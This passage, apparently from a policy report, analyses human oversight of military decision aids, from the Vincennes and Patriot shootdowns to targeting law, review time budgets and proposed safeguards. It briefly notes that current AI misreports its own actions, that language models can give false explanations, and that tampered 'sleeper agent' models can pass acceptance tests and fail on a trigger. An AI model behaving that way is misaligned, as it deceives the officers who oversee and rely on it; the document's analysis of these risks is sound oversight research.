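The Navy's evidence doesn't support the many retellings in which the machine identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. CSET writes that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, and Kahn and colleagues repeat this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. But Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators couldn't tell how big the plane was, and a sailor gave it its first label, "assumed enemy".

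Aegis showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a Mode III code, both of which fit an airliner. Neither proved that it was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes. Still, Fogarty thought the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The crew had correct data and failed to use it, which is under-reliance in effect, but there is little sign that anyone distrusted the machine. Rogers' adviser on air threats relied too much on people. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude available on a screen in front of him, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

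It is also uncertain how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the issue. Rogers had known of the possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the plane had not answered his warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but it wasn't heading for his ship. The recordings don't resolve this question, because investigators could not extract the console actions of Rogers and his two main advisers.

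### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot, a U.S. Army air defence system, had the opposite problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where its software was wrong and crews acted on it. Its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Three incidents involved friendly forces:

- On 23 March, local time, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.
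- Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody died.
- About a week after that, a battery shot down an American F/A-18C and killed the pilot. The system had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. Ding reports that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

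The Tornado case is the best documented. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* confirms the misidentification, and the junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, though it seemed normal to the aircraft's crew. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes the Patriot crew as inexperienced and without a direct link to battalion headquarters. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hesitating could have killed them if the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, as the system classified it, but Iraq fired no such missiles.

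Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shootdown, but adds that other systems might have prevented it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a working transponder would have saved the aircraft, the shootdown depended on the transponder's failure as well as on the automation.

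In automatic engagement mode, a Patriot fires unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks and ranks targets and a person gives the order to fire. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but links this to the communications equipment, so the phrase probably means that the crew was fighting without its headquarters rather than that the Patriot was firing automatically. According to CSET, operators in some of the 2003 incidents were using semi-automatic mode and confirmed a wrong identification themselves.

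The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and used a largely automatic procedure, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

The Patriot batteries wrongly destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But they engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and these two aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. (Ding gives 25 per cent, but he includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot didn't fire.) This is the same base-rate problem as with the hidden missile launchers. Testing would probably have missed it, because at one error in 20,500 flights, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have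 a 95 per cent chance of ending without a wrong shot.

### Two services, two habits

CSET compares the two systems because they offer similar levels of automation, while the Army and Navy used them differently.

| | Navy practice with Aegis | Army practice with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies aircraft | Several sailors, even in automatic modes | Mostly the software, with automatic engagement as the default |
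| Training | Warns that equipment may fail and makes the watch team responsible | Rote drills that encouraged fast reactions and trust |
| Fatal mistake | The crew didn't use correct data | Crews accepted wrong classifications |

CSET concludes that an organisation can build a bias into its procedures in either direction, and that neither approach prevents every accident. The evidence is strong for the Patriot but weaker for the Navy, because CSET illustrates the Navy's attitude with a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual does tell crews to doubt their transponder equipment. But it also tells them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes, which does little to protect airliners.

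The accidents differed in circumstances as well as doctrine. The Vincennes was in a gunfight, while the Patriot crews were waiting for missiles. To isolate the effect of doctrine, a navy would have to run the same simulated attack with some Aegis crews following their own rules and others following the Army's.

### Operators or designers

In 1988 the blame fell mainly on the sailors, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which drew on leaks of Fogarty's findings. Ding argues that the more important mistakes happened years earlier, when officials and contractors designed the software. They used a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system, in that order. Operators give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. This leads to accidents because screens are hard to use, designers don't learn how crews will really use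 the system, and known faults stay in place.

His source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built it. Jaffe had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

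The evidence on Patriot is stronger. Testers had found before the war that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. Ding also describes a 1991 failure in which a Patriot didn't intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The system had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

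Operator error explains more of the Vincennes case. The crew's radio warnings to the Airbus gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so sailors in the same room could read the numbers. Crist blamed the air-threat adviser for not glancing at his screen. An arrow showing a climb would have made the coordinator's mistake easier to catch, but only for an officer who looked at the display.

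Ding points out that the 153-page investigation never mentions RCA. Fogarty and Crowe did see that the displays had contributed, and they recommended design changes, including altitude on the large shared screens and a transponder query that follows the selected aircraft. But they didn't ask how the displays came to be designed that way.

Ding's cases can't establish the wider claim that waterfall development makes accidents more likely, because they don't provide the necessary comparison. Ding says most military software was developed this way, so most systems without a famous accident were too. His one contrasting case is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. But that operation lasted only 17 days, and the software controlled no weapons. Ding accepts these limits and acknowledges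 that operators can't foresee every situation. In the Air Force's DASH trials, programmers watch battle managers at work, which is the method Ding favours. This should reveal a screen that is hard to use sooner than a fault that appears once in 20,500 flights.

### Why accidents cannot be counted as rates

These investigations show that people can kill by following wrong machine output or by failing to use correct output. They also reveal causes that a survey would probably miss, such as a query left pointing at an airport. But investigators seldom study cases where a crew rightly trusted or overruled the software, so accident investigations can't show how common either mistake is.

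Accident counts alone cannot show whether following a machine's advice is riskier than rejecting it, because they leave out how often crews did each. Suppose investigators find ten accidents in which crews followed bad advice and two in which they rejected good advice. If those crews had followed the software 100,000 times and rejected it 1,000 times, following it would have led to an accident once in 10,000 decisions, and rejecting it once in 500. Laboratory experiments can count both kinds of decision, though in much simpler tasks.

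### From fixed rules to fluent text

Aegis and Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, and their output was mostly numbers and a few labels. Once engineers know that a Patriot mistakes aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, they can change the rule and warn the crews. But nobody can list every mistake a language model might make. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI's errors often look plausible. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *The AI Danger In the Making* warns that current AI also misreports its own actions.

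The spoken reports on the Vincennes were the closest equivalent to a language model's output. They sounded confident and matched what everyone expected, and the officer who received them didn't check them against the figure on his screen. A staff officer who reads a model's summary of the air picture and never opens the radar data could make the same mistake. The comparison is limited because the officer on the Vincennes knew the sailors he was listening to, and a model may fail in ways that no sailor would.

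An inquiry into such a case would also need better records than Fogarty had. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators would need a record of the exact model version, its instructions, the data it received and the words on the officer's screen.

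## Whether human oversight works as the rules assume

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war against Iran, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, which CSET quotes in a July 2026 study, he said that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the person deciding needs time to examine what the software produced in those seconds. The rules on military AI mostly assume that this person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

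### What the rules require

The oldest requirement comes from the law of war. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the main ones as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. An ICRC-commissioned report cites these rules in discussing software that helps people decide whom or what to attack.

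"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target. A battery commander facing an incoming missile can lawfully check less than a planner with a week to spare. It is harder to say what the law requires of a headquarters that created the time pressure itself by nominating more targets than its staff can examine. A commander could argue that no more checking was feasible that day, but a critic could reply that ordering fewer strikes would have left time for it.

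The best-known American rule is narrower. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The phrase also concerns what a weapon's design makes possible, and an officer who can refuse any target may still approve them all without reading them.

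The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so IAPS concludes that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking those already selected. Its requirements for realistic testing, clear displays and trained operators therefore apply when an air defence battery performs these functions, but probably not when a staff officer gets the same ranking from separate software on her laptop.

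The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision aids. Under its training clause, states should make sure people who use or approve the use of military AI understand its limits well enough to make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover decision aids? |
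|---|---|---|
| Duty of precaution | Binding law | Yes, since it applies to every attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, with an update due | Only as part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Draft text, no treaty | Not directly |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| Proposals in Congress | Not yet law | Partly |

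Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that the UN talks have long concentrated on the weapon at the end of the targeting process, and Just Security reports that states still disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon. The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Australia's partners use three different policy wordings on human judgement, so officers in the same coalition headquarters may be working to different rules.

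In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline had passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI. But its clause on commanders' accountability mainly concerns civil liberties and privacy, and nothing in it specifies how closely anyone must examine a target.

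Congress may go further than the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would extend it to mission planning. The Senate committee's version would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither proposal was law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

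The Pentagon may have changed the approver's role without publishing the change. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* summarises a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to the summary, commands no longer require approval of each engagement in advance; commanders supervise AI-generated recommendations and can veto them. This evidence is second-hand, and only the doctrine's 2018 edition is public. If the summary is right, strikes now go ahead unless a commander vetoes them, so an officer who falls behind on reviews no longer delays them.

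### What a reviewer sees in the targeting cycle

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common view that decision aids are harmless because a person makes the final decision. They examine how the duty of precaution works within the joint targeting cycle, the process by which a headquarters chooses, approves and strikes targets. Drawing on reports about Israel's army, they argue that aids can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The Israeli army rejects much of that reporting, but the cycle itself supports part of their argument, because each phase passes on a result and leaves out some of the reasons for it.

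| Phase | What a reviewer sees | What she can check | What she may have lost sight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander's aims and limits | Whether a kind of target serves the aims | How the software turns the guidance into scores |
| 2. Target development | A building or person, with sources and a confidence score | Dates, the newest image, a second source | Whether two sources repeat the same old entry |
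| 3. Capabilities analysis | Ranked weapons and estimates of civilian harm | Blast radius, weather, availability | Assumptions about who is in nearby buildings |
| 4. Decision and assignment | A list of targets, each with a unit to strike it | Priority and legal advice | Doubts that an analyst raised in phase 2 |
| 5. Planning and execution | A strike order and perhaps live video | Whether the target has moved or civilians have arrived | Why the target is on the list |
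| 6. Assessment | Pictures of the damage | Whether the weapon hit the intended spot | Who was inside, and whether the target was military |

IAPS describes a case that spans several of these phases. Software combines intercepted calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts into a ranked target list, with an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one target and gets strike options that limit the risk to civilians. When the target prepares to move, she asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area, and the software proposes a weapon with a larger blast, with a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander, an officer and a military lawyer weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target escapes.

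This oversight can fail even though the software flags the larger blast and three people consider it. Suppose the estimate rises from two civilian deaths to six. The three can debate whether four more deaths are acceptable without noticing that both figures were calculated as if an apartment block next door were empty. If 40 people live there, both estimates are wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

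A careful check is therefore most valuable during target development, because the later phases largely take the target's identity for granted. American standards for this work predate the current aids. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on target development, which warns that carelessness can have strategic consequences. A check limited to the final recommendation could still come too late, because a mistranslated phone call can make the recommendation wrong before any target list exists. Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and recommending targets as separate uses of AI with separate problems.

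Brigades and divisions use a shorter cycle, in which they decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* matches AI tools to each step. In a small headquarters, the same few officers may handle several steps. This makes them more likely to remember why a target is on the list, but leaves fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes.

### A time budget for approval

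Suppose that a proper review of one building takes 30 minutes:

- 3 minutes to read the recommendation and its sources
- 5 minutes to compare the newest image with older ones
- 8 minutes to look for a source that doesn't depend on the others
- 6 minutes to find out who lives and works nearby
- 5 minutes to weigh the expected harm with a lawyer
- 3 minutes to record the reasons

Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender name, which is too short even for the reading a review requires. If a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each do this work for eight hours a day, they have 9,600 minutes a day to divide among all the targets.

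| Targets a day | Comparable to | Minutes per target | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | The average day of the American campaign against Iran | 28 | 22 |
| 1,000 | The first day of that campaign | 9.6 | 63 |
| 3,000 | One European general's goal | 3.2 | 188 |

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the figure for the first day, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) gives the general's goal. The review times and the number of reviewers are invented. On an average day, this team's approval can be a real check, but on the first day reviewers have to skip about two-thirds of the work.

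Sorting the targets would help. If 800 of the 1,000 are tanks and launchers in open country that need four minutes each, they take 3,200 minutes. That leaves 32 minutes for each of the 200 buildings. The sorting has to use facts that anyone can see, such as whether the target is a building. If the headquarters had sorted by its database entries, the school at Minab would have been given four minutes, because it was listed as a military site.

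A headquarters can also do much of the work before a war. RUSI attributes the pace of the strikes on Iran to decades of collected data. For targets already on file, the most urgent task on the day is to check what has changed. Comparing old and new images of 1,000 sites at five minutes each takes 83 hours, which 11 people could do in one shift. This check works only if recent images exist and the original file was sound.

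Even 30 minutes of review won't help if all the information available to the reviewer comes from the same outdated entry, or if her superiors punish her for slowing the strikes. Exercises that include deliberately wrong targets would show whether a headquarters' reviewers catch them before approving a strike.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

CSET and IAPS have proposed safeguards for decision aids that overlap in part.

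| Safeguard | Proposal | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use an aid (CSET) | Plausible |
| Operator qualification | People involved in lethal operations pass an exam, and units renew their certification regularly (CSET) | Plausible |
| Reliability standards for purchase | Suppliers show that an aid follows its users' intent, resists tampering and gives a readable account of its reasoning (IAPS) | Experiments support accuracy; support for readable reasoning is weak |
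| Monitoring | Units share performance data, and a responsible AI officer records mistakes (CSET) | Plausible |
| Named accountability | One person in the chain of command answers for each engagement (IAPS) | Absent |

Strong evidence that aids fail outside the conditions they suit supports limiting their scope. Maven, for example, recognised far fewer objects in bad weather. Banning its use for identification in such weather would prevent those mistakes if units obeyed the ban and had something better to use, but neither is certain in combat. A warning built into the software might work better than an instruction in an order, but that would also need testing.

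The best evidence for qualifying officers is the gap between West Point cadets and the public, but training may not explain that gap. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained too, and their training encouraged them to trust the software. A qualifying exam should therefore include wrong recommendations that look convincing, and officers who approve too many of them should fail. The Political Declaration's training clause contains no such test, so a state could comply with it by giving officers a lecture.

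Purchase standards have the best experimental support, at least for accuracy. In experiments, people made better decisions with more accurate software, although they accepted more of its rare mistakes. Requiring readable reasoning is more doubtful, because language models can generate false explanations of their output. IAPS specifies that the explanation must be faithful, but a buyer would need a way to verify that. IAPS also warns of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they fail when a particular trigger appears in use. Acceptance tests can easily miss these models because they behave normally during testing.

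The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's independent test office check that the systems the bill covers work against an enemy who adapts. However, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Bloomberg (2026) reported a March memo in which the Pentagon promised testing standards and clear accountability for Maven, but the promise doesn't show that reviewers now catch more errors.

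Monitoring would give armies the data they lack, and the Senate committee's proposed repository would include near misses as well as failures. But recording a fault doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Testers knew before the 2003 war that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, and nobody corrected this. CSET's responsible AI officer would therefore need the power to stop a unit from using an aid, not just to file reports.

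Naming a responsible person may make her more careful, but none of the studies of military decision aids discussed here tested this. It could also lead to her being blamed for a process she couldn't control. An officer with 3.2 minutes per target can approve 150 targets a day without preventing any mistakes. The commander who set the number of targets had more influence on the outcome, so accountability should include that choice. IAPS also recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the cycle. At 1,000 targets a day, a single 30-minute review of each takes 63 people, so following this recommendation would require far fewer strikes or far more staff.

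### The case for deferring to a tested machine

People also die when review is slow. A rocket launcher can fire on a town while a strike against it awaits approval, and a missile may reach an aircraft before the warning does. Retired General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. He favours using AI in target selection. Some of that unused information might have shown that a target was wrong, so software can improve a review as well as rush it.

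Others doubt that a person can approve everything. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a government symposium that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. He told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable. *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), an article on a U.S. Army blog, describes "cognitive compression", in which the interval between sensing and acting becomes too short for people to intervene meaningfully. This already happens in missile defence, but it is a less convincing description of a planned strike on a building, where the headquarters usually chooses the time.

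How much a review helps depends on the reviewer and on how much harm each mistake does. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A rested officer catches 12 of the wrong ones and refuses 5 per cent of the right ones. An exhausted officer catches only 4 of the wrong ones and refuses 10 per cent of the right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong strikes prevented | Right strikes refused | Right strikes refused for each wrong one prevented |
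|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 12 | 49 | 4 |
| Exhausted | 4 | 98 | 25 |

The rested officer's review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about four times as bad as a missed target. For the exhausted officer's review to be worthwhile, a wrong strike has to be about 25 times as bad. If the targets are missiles heading for a crowded base, missing one may be as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft, and the crew should probably let a well-tested system fire. If the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, refusing a strike does little harm, and a wrong strike could kill a hundred children. Letting officers sleep is an alternative to deferring to the machine, and the table shows that it would help a great deal.

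A machine's accuracy can justify deferring to it only on questions of fact. Even if it identifies launchers better than any officer, that does not justify letting it decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI, a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgement. An army could require meaningful human control over the choice to attack and still let software decide whether a shape in a picture is a launcher.

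To justify more deference on identification, testers would have to compare how the aid alone, officers alone and officers with the aid perform on the same cases, with some of the officers short of sleep. The cases should include decoys, bad weather and outdated files in roughly the proportions expected in war, and the testers should report results separately for each kind of target. If an aid makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases.

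A new version of the model or a new enemy tactic would make some of that evidence outdated. Directive 3000.09 already requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, and the Pentagon could extend this requirement to decision aids. Headquarters that defer to an aid should also keep checking a random sample of its recommendations in full. After Israeli staff reportedly stopped such checks on Lavender's list, they had no reliable way to notice if its error rate rose.
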